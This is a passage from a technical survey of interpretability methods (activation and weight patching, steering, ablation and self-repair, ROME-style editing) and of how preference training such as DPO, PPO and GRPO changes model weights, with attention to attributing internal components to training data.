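Step 2 (denoising) tests whether the head's output is enough to restore the behaviour, and step 3 (noising) tests whether the behaviour needs it. The results can differ this much if another head carries the same information, so that either head is nearly enough. An engineer who ran only step 3 would then wrongly conclude that the head hardly matters. If the model instead needed both heads at once, copying in one head's output would restore little of the behaviour, and replacing that output would disrupt much of it.

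The choice of measure also affects the result. If "superb" and "flawed" were the only options, step 3 would lower the probability of "superb" from 0.95 to 0.92, while the same half-point drop in the score difference, from +0.5 to 0, would lower it from 0.62 to 0.50. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer score differences because components' contributions to a score add up, whereas probabilities level off near 1. A score difference can still mislead, since a patch that only damages the model may lower the score for "flawed" and look like a success, so it helps to check both scores separately.

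The result covers only the contrast between "my" and "her". Both texts contain the arithmetic error, so this experiment can't show which components detect it, or whether any do. Testing that would require a second pair of texts, one with the error and one without.

### Paths and a gradient shortcut

The head in the example could affect the final scores directly or through later components. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) describes a method for separating these two effects. The method passes the head's new output to one chosen destination and gives every other component the old output. Suppose the engineer sends the new output straight to the final scores, and the difference rises from −1 to 0. The head's direct effect is then 1 of the 3 points, and the other 2 depend on later components.

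Exact patching needs a separate run for every component tested, which is slow in a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass:

estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) · ∇M

M is the measured score and ∇M is its gradient with respect to the activation. Like an influence function, attribution patching uses a linear approximation around the model's current state, which can be inaccurate here because the change in the activation is often large. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects.

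*AtP* (2024) describes two ways attribution patching misses important components. An attention head may already attend so strongly to one token that small changes have no effect, although a large change would. Positive and negative effects can also cancel in the gradient. The paper addresses the first problem by recomputing the attention exactly and the second by dropping random parts of the backward pass. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a curvature term to the estimate, which captures most of the error. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components caused 80% of the error on GPT-2, so a few exact patches can improve the whole set of estimates. Attribution patching is useful for choosing candidates, but claims about a particular component still need an exact patch.

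### Steering

A researcher steers a model by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations during text generation, as Xiao and Aranguri did with their behaviour vector. Successful steering shows that the model responds to the direction, but it is poor evidence that the behaviour is located where the researcher added the direction.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, demonstrated the problem in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. They started from an existing method that selects the 16 heads whose activations best separate true answers from false ones, then adds a direction to each head's activations. This made the model's answers more truthful. Doing the same at 16 random heads worked much worse, which made the selected heads look special.

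Wang and Veitch then looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They trained the edits on pairs of true and false answers, using an objective similar to DPO's. Edits at the selected heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the layers, but in many cases edits at random heads did too. They also tried editing 24 heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that head alone was enough. The original advantage of the selected heads came from using a weak edit.

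The edits were themselves a small form of preference training, and the same preference pairs could produce the same behaviour through many different attention heads. Finding a head that controls flattery therefore wouldn't show that the labellers' feedback changed that head.

### Compensation and unnatural activations

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant because other components compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that after researchers ablated one attention layer, another layer's effect grew. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 70% of the lost effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a way to calculate this compensation. If an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the correct answer's score, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for 0.3.

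Removing a component can lower a model's score by less than the component contributed, which can look like backup components switching on to repair the damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. Suppose a head adds 3 points and a later neuron always subtracts a third of whatever the head adds, for a total of 2. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the score falls by 2 rather than 3, even though the neuron follows the same rule as before.

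Researchers tested whether later components act as a backup that switches on when a key neuron's signal weakens, using four models with seven to nine billion weights that judged statements true or false. They reduced the neuron's signal in steps rather than deleting it. Such a backup should do nothing until the reduction reaches some threshold, but the later components mostly responded in proportion to it. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, with 52 opposing the signal and 16 reinforcing it. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the responses at strengths in between fairly well (R² from 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model).

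This is good evidence that at least some apparent self-repair is present before any ablation. However, Ahmad and colleagues studied only components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Whichever explanation is right, a small ablation effect does not show that a component does little. Ablating several components together, or patching in both directions, gives a better indication of how much a component does.

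Interventions can also create activations that the model would never normally produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of intervention methods do this. Such activations can be harmless if later layers respond as they normally would, but they can also trigger computations that ordinary text never triggers. The paper proposes a training penalty that keeps learned interventions closer to natural activations. The penalty improved results on synthetic tasks, but this does not show that it works in a large language model.

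A simpler precaution is to patch in activations from a real, closely matched text. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of corrupting the text could lead to different conclusions about where in the model a behavior is located, and recommended swapping words over adding random noise. Even then, the patched run combines activations from two texts and may still produce unusual ones.

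### Patching between checkpoints

The methods so far cannot separate what preference training changed from what the model had already learned in pretraining. Cross-checkpoint patching comes closer by running the same text through checkpoints from before and after a training stage, then copying activations from one into the other.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) used this approach to study entity tracking, or following the information in a text about several objects. Two fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B did this better than the original model but used the same basic mechanism. Copying the outputs of one group of attention heads from a fine-tuned model into the original was enough to match the fine-tuned model's performance.

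The change may also be confined to a few directions. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying activations along 16 directions at layer 18 recovered 91–94% of a fine-tuned model's performance. In the same paper, copying only the part of the activations that lay in a particular periodic pattern raised accuracy just one percentage point, from 36.3% to 37.3%, so a recognisable pattern in the activations is not necessarily what makes the fine-tuned model better.

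*Represented but misread* (2026) compared OLMo 2 before and after supervised fine-tuning, using texts that end with an instruction or question. On the study's measure, the base model scored −0.12 and the fine-tuned model −0.50. Copying the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model at the positions of the text kept the base model's score close to the original at every layer tested. Copying the layer 12 activations at the positions after the text lowered the score to −0.50. This suggests that fine-tuning changed how the model used the text more than how it represented the text.

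In another comparison in the same paper, the copied activations brought the base model to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model they came from scored only −0.04. Neither original model shows this effect, so it comes from combining the two. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) partly controls for this problem by also copying activations for the same input from one checkpoint to the other, which measures the disturbance from the transfer alone. The study found no sign that the later training had changed how the model represents a carried digit in arithmetic, but it used only 15 pairs of problems.

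### Swapping weights

Even a clean cross-checkpoint patch doesn't show which weights changed, because a head may pass on a new signal that comes from altered weights several layers earlier. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead copied the weights, rather than the activations, of one attention head or neuron from an instruction-tuned model into its base model, and kept the text the same. They measured how far this moved the base model's activations towards a direction associated with following the instruction, as a share of the gap between the two models.

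Sun and colleagues compared copying activations with copying weights on an instruction to answer in capital letters. Copying activations mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights identified neurons in early layers. Few components ranked highly on both lists. Removing the middle-layer heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little. The early neurons mattered in both tests. They infer that the early neurons produce the signal and the heads collect and route it, which fits the results.

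An exact test of every neuron in a model with 13 billion weights took about 20 days on three graphics cards. A gradient-based approximation took 28 seconds but matched the exact test on only 49% of the top 1,000 neurons.

This is the most direct method here for locating where training changed a behaviour. But all of post-training separates the two models, so the result does not isolate the effect of preference data. Swapping weights between the checkpoints just before and just after DPO would narrow the change to the preference stage, but the result would still combine the effects of every feedback item in that stage.

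### Does location tell an engineer where to edit?

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) is the standard test of whether a behaviour can be changed at the place where it is found, using facts as the test case. It introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching with three runs. The first is a normal run on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The second adds random noise to the subject's tokens, which usually stops the model from giving the right answer. The third repeats the noisy run but restores one activation from the normal run.

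The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts, and they tested this with a weight edit called ROME:

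new W = W + u · vᵀ

W is a matrix in one MLP. The vector v responds to the subject, here the Space Needle, and u shifts the output so that the model gives a new answer, such as Paris. On a standard set of facts, 99.8% of the edits produced the intended answer, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored where the edits were made.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits to a fact work best at the layers where tracing has the strongest effect for that fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and edited each fact at several layers. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to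 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. In their view, tracing shows where information is present, which is a separate question from where an edit would work best. Both studies used models that are now old and covered only simple facts, but later work has found the same gap between tracing and editing elsewhere.

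Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested whether locating the components that matter for a task can guide further training. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and repeatedly located the important components for each task. These components changed during training, more in attention than in the MLPs, even for tasks the model already did well. On arithmetic, training only 800 components located beforehand worked better than training everything, but no better than training 800 random ones. Choosing components located after training did help, but this requires having already done the training.

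Chen and colleagues argue that locating components is more useful for factual knowledge, because the MLPs change less. Their evidence is modest. When they trained a model to forget a set of biology facts, the forgetting score was 0.736 with located components and 0.716 with randomly chosen ones.

Results with AI agents are also mixed. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used an overseer's corrections of agents' mistakes to train LoRA updates, either in the usual way or aimed at a located part of the model. With a Qwen model, the targeted version outperformed the usual one in all three runs and reduced the burden on the overseer by 84–86%. With Gemma, Nemo, OLMo 3 and Phi-4, the targeted version collapsed, damaged good behaviour or gave unstable results. An engineer who wants to reduce flattery can at best treat location as a suggestion of what to try, and would need to compare any edit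 there with the same edit at random locations.

### Patches that use an unused pathway

Researchers often patch a single direction in the activations instead of a component's whole output, and they may train that direction to maximize the patch's effect. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned that such a patch can succeed through a pathway the model does not normally use.

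Patching activations along a direction can change a network's output even if the network does not normally use that direction. For example, a small network has three hidden units, which hold x, 0 and x for an input x. The first unit has no connection to the output, which is twice the second unit plus the third and so equals x. On input 1, the units hold (1, 0, 1). Patching in the value from input 5 along a direction that mixes the first two units equally changes them to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the network's output for input 5, so the direction seems to carry the input. But the output changed because the patch used the difference in the first unit to activate the second, which is always zero when the network runs normally.

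Makelov and colleagues found similar cases in a language model. They also showed that patching one direction in an MLP is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style weight edit. An edit could therefore work through an unused pathway even in a layer that doesn't store the fact, which would help explain what Hase and colleagues saw.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". The original test removes the part of a direction that cannot affect the output and checks whether the patch still works. In the small network, even the third unit fails this test, with a patched output of 1.8 instead of 5, although it plainly carries the signal. Wu and colleagues also consider the language-model evidence weak, because the suspect patches in MLP layers produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases.

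The reply shows that the test is too strict, but the (3, 2, 1) example still holds. Whether to call it an illusion depends on what the researcher is asking. The silent pathway may interest someone studying everything the network could do, but explaining why a model praised a particular plan requires finding the pathway it used.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (*Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026) provide a more practical check. They start from the odd fact that a trained direction often changes the answer more than copying the whole activation does. When a researcher splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up to roughly the effect of the whole. If one direction moves a score by 6 points and the whole activation moves it by 4, the rest must move it back by about 2. Training that rewards a larger effect will therefore tend to find a direction that leaves out the opposing part.

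In a small Qwen model that judged film reviews, one trained direction in the last state before the output had three times the effect of copying the whole state. Across 14 models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that most of this excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the whole state's effect instead of exceeding it. Copying the whole state involves no training, so it is a useful baseline for any learned direction.

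### Making weights the unit of analysis

Most of these methods examine activations, or treat a head or neuron as one piece. Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves into parts that each perform one function. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first method in the current line of work, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It worked on toy models but required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a more robust version that needs less compute and used it on slightly larger models. Later work applied it to a single layer of GPT-2 small.

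The newest version, called VPD, comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction in its input (v) and writes one direction to its output (u), like the change that ROME adds. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. VPD trains the pieces to add up to the original weights, with a correction term for anything left over. Only a few pieces should matter for any given text, and removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, should leave the model's output almost unchanged.

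The last condition is the hardest to check because there are so many combinations. The 2025 method tried random ones, while VPD searches for those that do the most damage. VPD is therefore less likely to miss a combination in which a seemingly unnecessary piece matters.

VPD decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights into pieces, many of which had recognisable roles. Some attention pieces spanned several heads, so patching one head at a time would have split them up. The researchers also used the pieces to rewrite by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions, and the edit had the intended effect.

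Min and colleagues studied a reward model based on Llama-3-8B, which is about 120 times as large. If the method works at that scale, researchers could decompose a model before and after preference training and compare the pieces, which none of the three papers does.

### What the finished weights leave out

Suppose two developers train models with identical weights, one using feedback from labellers who rewarded praise and the other using feedback from labellers who rewarded length, with flattery as a side effect. Every ablation, patch, steering test and decomposition would give the same results for both models, because these methods use only the weights and a text. They could identify the head that makes "superb" likely, but not which labellers' feedback led to it.

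Comparing checkpoints helps narrow the cause to a stage of training. A single deliberate edit can also leave a recognisable mark. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the simple form of a ROME edit can reveal which layer someone edited. The labeller's choice about the poem leaves no such mark among thousands of other updates. To connect the head to that choice, the engineer would also need the training data and a way to estimate how each item changed the head.

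## What changes in the weights during preference training

Anyone with a model's checkpoints from before and after preference training can subtract one from the other to get the total change in each weight. This change is the combined effect of all the feedback items. It is usually tiny, even when the model behaves very differently.

### Toxic words after DPO

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium (355 million weights) less toxic. The chosen answers in the 24,576 preference pairs were GPT-2's continuations of Wikipedia sentences, and the rejected ones came from a version of GPT-2 steered towards toxicity, so no person labelled the pairs.

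They first looked for the weights that promote toxic words in the original model. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise toxic comments from the last layer's residual stream, and used the probe's weights as a direction for toxicity. Each MLP neuron adds its own vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Some of these vectors pointed roughly along the toxic direction and promoted swear words or insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's residual stream lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, while DPO lowered it to 0.208.

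After DPO, every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, and the toxic vectors were practically unchanged. But the neurons that add those vectors had become less active, because small changes across many layers had shifted the residual stream away from the values that activate those neurons. Lee and colleagues could make the model toxic again by reactivating the vectors, so DPO had not removed the model's ability to produce toxic text.

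Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of the improvement came from those neurons. They trained four models on the same pairs and picked the 256 neurons in each whose vectors were most closely aligned with the toxic direction. They then set these neurons' activations in each original model to their average values after DPO.

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the drop from patching 256 toxic neurons | Share from patching every neuron that moved away from toxicity |
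|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% | 117% |

The toxic neurons explain between 2.5% and 24% of the effect. The rest comes from small shifts in activation across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less to the toxic direction and the others contributed more. These changes largely cancelled within each layer, leaving a modest net reduction.

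The patch in the table's last column leaves out the neurons that moved towards toxicity, so it isn't surprising that it beat DPO in two models. The result confirms that the widespread small shifts matter, but the patch doesn't reproduce what DPO did. The division into helpful and harmful neurons depends on using a single toxic direction. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2, many neurons reduced toxicity along one and increased it along another.

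They also imitated DPO without training by changing the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each. They raised the activation if the neuron's vector pointed away from toxicity and lowered it if the vector pointed towards toxicity. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, though the generated text overlapped less with the reference text. As with Wang and Veitch's edits to random heads, quite different internal changes had similar effects on behaviour.

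### How small changes add up

PPO seems to have a similar effect on the weights. For a course project, *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?*, Anand and Getzen (2024) trained GPT-2 to write more positive text, using a sentiment classifier to supply the reward. The average sentiment score rose from 0.27 to 0.80, while almost all the weights kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with their original values. The vectors that promote words such as "useless" and "mediocre" remained. Multiplying the input weights of the most negative neurons by ten lowered the score to 0.43. Some of the negative neurons had become more active after PPO, so their activity alone doesn't explain the improvement.

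A cosine of 0.99 still allows a change equal to 14% of a vector's length, and 0.9998 allows about 2%. Even 2% can matter a great deal. Suppose a neuron takes in 1,024 numbers from the residual stream, each either 1 or −1. It multiplies each by a weight of 0.05 or −0.05 and adds up the products. If the signs follow no pattern, the sum will typically be about 1.6 in size. Now training moves every weight by 0.001, which is 2% of its size:

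- If the moves have random signs, the sum changes by about 0.03.
- If each move has the same sign as the number it multiplies, the sum rises by 1.02.

The size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect. Two changes to a neuron's input weights can each leave a cosine of about 0.9998 between the old and new weights, while one has 32 times the effect of the other. Training tends to produce the kind with the larger effect, because the gradient for a neuron's input weights is proportional to its input activations. The effect is largest on texts that produce activations similar to those in training, and it can grow as it passes through later layers.

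It can also be a poor guide to where training had its effect. Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, trained three models with GRPO on school mathematics, science questions and programming. For each weight matrix they computed

displacement = ‖W_after − W_before‖ / ‖W_before‖

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Displacement was largest in the attention and MLP matrices, and larger for mathematics than for the other tasks. The layer-normalisation weights, which rescale activations, hardly moved. But these were LoRA runs with corrections only on attention and MLP matrices, so the researchers had ruled out most other changes from the start. The programming runs also used half the learning rate and a smaller correction, which would reduce displacement whatever the task.

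Ghosh and colleagues used these measurements to restrict training to the first two and last two layers. On one programming benchmark, a Nemotron model scored 8.8% before training, 6.3% after unrestricted training and 10.1% after restricted training. There was no comparison run restricted to four other layers, so the gain may come from training less of the model rather than from the choice of layers. The rewards came from checks on the answers and their format, not from human judgements.

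### Does training change only a small subnetwork?

Measures such as displacement don't show whether a few weights moved a lot or all of them moved a little. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) counted the weights that moved in public models trained with PPO, GRPO, DPO and four other algorithms. A weight counted as unchanged if it moved by 0.00001 or less.

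By this measure, between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same. The figure was 81.4% for the DPO stage of the eight-billion-weight Tülu 3 model. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, typically left only 6–15% unchanged. The weights that changed in preference training were spread fairly evenly over the layers.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated a DPO run from the same starting point but froze every weight that had not changed the first time. The new model scored slightly better on average than the fully trained one (41.9 against 40.3), and 94% of their weights matched. Much of that match is automatic, because the frozen weights had by definition hardly moved in the full run, so the benchmark result is better evidence that training only the other weights was enough.

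Preference data does not always produce sparse changes. When DPO used answers unlike those the model would normally write, only 7–8% of the weights stayed the same. Mukherjee and colleagues think sparsity occurs mainly because the training answers are already likely under the model, so learning from them requires little change.

#### Rounding

Much of the apparent sparsity comes from how computers store weights. Most models use a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Training programs usually accumulate the updates in a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights and round that copy to BF16 whenever they run the model.

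*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured the effect of this rounding under GRPO in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% of the BF16 values stayed the same. A change shows up in BF16 only if it is larger than roughly 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008, which takes about 26 full steps in the same direction at the paper's learning rate of 0.000003.

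*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found the same pattern in a Qwen model with 30 billion weights. Sparsity was low in the 32-bit weights, much higher in BF16 and highest in an 8-bit format.

The update that includes the poem item could change nearly every weight in the 32-bit copy while leaving 99% of the BF16 values unchanged. Its effect would remain in the 32-bit copy and might help push a BF16 value over the rounding threshold hundreds of steps later. An auditor with only the published BF16 weights would see that the value had changed, but not the many small updates that changed it.

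#### The same places change in different runs

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the sparsity a surface artifact but argue that rounding alone can't explain it. They point out that the more precise copy of the weights keeps accumulating updates, so a weight that training pushed steadily in one direction would eventually change. They recounted with a test suited to BF16 and found that 36–92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6–19% after supervised fine-tuning.

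Different runs also tended to change the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same checkpoint with different data and algorithms. In one middle layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues had found a similar overlap between DPO runs with different random seeds.

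To find out why, Zhu and colleagues rotated the matrices in two layers of a model before training, which changed the weights but not the function the model computed. The overlap with the set of weights changed in an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. The starting weights therefore strongly influence where changes appear. Rounding may be one reason, since small weights need smaller updates to change visibly, and rotation alters which weights are small. Visible changes did fall on small weights more often than chance would predict.

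If different datasets change many of the same weights, the list of changed weights is weak evidence of which data caused the changes. The size and direction of the changes may be more informative, but overlap doesn't measure them. Most of these experiments rewarded correct answers in mathematics or programming. Zhu and colleagues also examined two models trained on preference pairs, one with DPO and one with its variant SimPO. As in the other models, the changes fell mostly outside the weights that contribute most to each matrix's main directions.

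### One direction or many?

The change to a weight matrix can be complicated entry by entry but simple as a whole. A standard method, singular value decomposition, writes the change as a sum of pieces in order of size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

As in VPD, each piece links one input direction (v) to one output direction (u), and σ sets its strength. The number of pieces with non-zero strength is the rank of the change. Sparsity and rank are independent. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has 0.1% non-zero entries but a rank of 1,000, while a matrix of the same size filled with ones has no zero entries and a rank of 1.

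Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes in Tülu 3 during DPO had on average 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. Yet Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, reported that the largest rank-one component of each matrix's change is nearly enough to reproduce the reasoning performance of models trained by reinforcement learning. They kept only that component, scaled it up to the size of the full change and added it to the original weights. The resulting models reached on average 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning or distillation needed many more components.

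Cai and colleagues say this recovers over 99% of the performance gain, but their measure divides the simplified model's total accuracy by the fully trained model's. If training raised accuracy from 60% to 80% and the simplified model scored 79.3%, it would have 99% of the accuracy but 96.5% of the gain. Recovering that much of the gain with one piece per matrix would still be impressive.

A weight change can have full rank even when its first piece is much stronger than the others. Suppose a change has 1,000 pieces, the first with strength 1 and the others with strength 0.05. The rank is 1,000, and the first piece is 20 times as strong as any other. But because the small pieces add up, the first piece accounts for only 29% of the sum of squared strengths, and it would have to be scaled up by a factor of 1.87 to match the size of the full change.

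In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in real updates, with one strong direction followed by a long tail of weaker ones that made up almost all of the change. The strong direction had little effect unless it was amplified. The result from Cai and colleagues therefore shows that amplifying one direction per matrix is enough to improve reasoning, but not that this direction produced 99% of the improvement in the trained model.

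The remaining pieces may matter for other abilities. When Ye and colleagues removed them and enlarged the first piece, most models did worse on tests of instruction following, knowledge and safety. One 32-billion-weight model fell from 53.4% to 46.7% on instruction following and from 86.6% to 82.2% on safety. A Llama model that had also received supervised training improved on safety, from 45.2% to 66.1%. The researchers conclude that the removed pieces preserve these abilities, but enlarging the first piece could also have caused the losses.

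LoRA may make weight changes look simpler than they would if every weight were trained. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) found that the dominant direction's share of the update grew early in training and was larger with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. These experiments also rewarded correct answers, so it remains unknown whether human preference data produces a similar dominant direction.

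A researcher who found such a direction would still have to learn which texts activate each piece of it and how that piece's output affects the answer. With one piece per matrix, a model with 32 layers and seven large matrices in each would have 224 pieces. Each piece mixes thousands of input numbers into thousands of output numbers and alters what later layers receive. Sparse changes are no easier to interpret, since 5% of eight billion weights is 400 million.

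### Comparing activations instead

Weight changes are hard to interpret, so some researchers compare the activations that two models produce on the same text. This is one approach to model diffing, the study of differences between related models. A common tool is the crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024. It is trained on both models' activations at once and learns one shared list of features, with a separate vector for each feature in each model. If a feature's vector is long in the later model and close to zero in the earlier one, training may have introduced that feature.

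Some of these apparently new features are not new. Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues showed in 2025 that the usual penalty for keeping features sparse can shrink a feature's direction in the earlier model to zero even when that model also represents the concept. The penalty can also split a shared concept into two features, one for each model. They reduced both problems by directly limiting the number of active features. When they compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, the features that remained specific to the chat model included several for refusing requests. That comparison covers all of post-training, not just preference training.

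A simpler comparison can reveal what a model was trained on if the training was narrow enough. In another 2025 paper, Minder and colleagues ran random, unrelated text through models fine-tuned on a single subject or task. They subtracted the original model's activations on the first few tokens from the fine-tuned model's. Adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations during generation made it write text that resembled its fine-tuning data. An AI agent with access to these results identified the subject of the training much better than one that could only question the model.

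Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to interpret. Researchers often use them to test auditing methods because they know what the training added. But the traces fine-tuning leaves in these models probably reflect overfitting, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed them. Preference data normally covers many subjects, so a method's success on a narrowly fine-tuned model is weak evidence that it would detect a tendency to flatter.

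### The total and its parts

All these comparisons start from the same sum:

W_after − W_before = ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + … + ΔW_T

Here ΔW₁ is the change at the first training step and ΔW_T the change at the last. The two checkpoints give only the total on the left side, which many different sequences of changes could produce. If a weight rose by 0.003, three feedback items might each have added 0.001, or one might have added 0.005 and another subtracted 0.002.

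Updates can also cancel completely. In a run with a reinforcement learning method called PRIME, Mukherjee and colleagues found that about 20% of the weights had changed by the end, and another 8% had changed during training but returned to their starting values. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would make that 8% look as if they had never changed. If the poem item had changed those weights, none of that change would remain in them, though it could have affected other weights in the meantime.

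Singular value decomposition of the change doesn't recover the individual items either. Ye and colleagues show that the gradient for a weight matrix is an average of rank-one matrices δxᵀ, one for each token, where x is the weight matrix's input at that token and δ measures how the training objective responds to its output. They take this as support for the dominance of one direction, but an average of thousands of rank-one matrices can have any rank up to the maximum. The decomposition then divides the total change into orthogonal components without using any information about who labelled what. One labeller's contribution may be spread over hundreds of these components, and the first component may combine the contributions of thousands of labellers.

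To divide the total weight change among the feedback items, a developer needs the same record of training batches and optimizer states that MAGIC works back through. Saving checkpoints more often helps, but with a checkpoint every 100 steps and 128 preference pairs in each batch, the difference between consecutive checkpoints still combines the effects of 12,800 judgements.

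## Attributing internal units to training data

An engineer who finds an attention head that makes "superb" more likely might want to know which labels strengthened it. Ranking feedback items by their effect on the model's answers won't identify those labels, because an item could encourage "superb" through other heads. Comparing checkpoints won't identify them either. Several research groups have therefore started to score training items by their effect on something inside the model. Most of them have worked with pretraining text or supervised examples, so their results apply to preference data only by analogy.

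### One attention head

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* adapts the influence function to a single component. It replaces the behaviour f with a probe, a number that measures how well the component does a particular job, and it keeps only that component's weights:

influence on the component = −∇f_probe · H⁻¹ · ∇L(item)

The gradients and the Hessian now cover perhaps a few thousand weights instead of the whole model, and EK-FAC approximates the inverse.

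The researchers tested this mainly on induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "Marlow Finch" occurred earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Finch" more likely after the next "Marlow". As the probe, they used the head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next token in repeated random sequences. They also studied previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one.

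They trained four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million weights, and saved checkpoints often while these heads formed. For the smallest model's induction head, they scored all 1,024,000 training samples from 1,000 consecutive steps and selected the top 100,000. They then retrained the models, either ignoring the gradients of the selected samples or inserting extra copies of them. They selected at most about 10% of the samples for any model.

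Ignoring these samples delayed or weakened the heads, and copying them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had almost no effect. Control samples that matched the inserted ones for repeated phrases, variety and subject area also had a weaker effect than the samples the method chose. This is good causal evidence that specific groups of training data affect a particular kind of component. The top samples were full of repetition: XML, LaTeX, code, and junk such as "Aczg" over and over.

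However, the heads ended up about equally strong whether the researchers removed the samples or copied them. The induction head continued to develop even when they ignored a random 95% of the samples. The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence, but the head could form without them, and they mostly affected how soon it formed. Preference training is much shorter than pretraining, so a delay might still be visible when training ends. In a longer run, removing the most influential items might make no difference to the finished model.

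The samples also weren't specific to one head. Those chosen for one induction head had roughly ten times as much estimated influence on induction heads as on most other heads, and retraining with them changed the other induction heads too. In the 160-million-weight model, some heads weakened while others grew stronger, possibly taking over their role. If an engineer removed the feedback items behind one flattery head, another head might replace it.

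#### What the restriction leaves out

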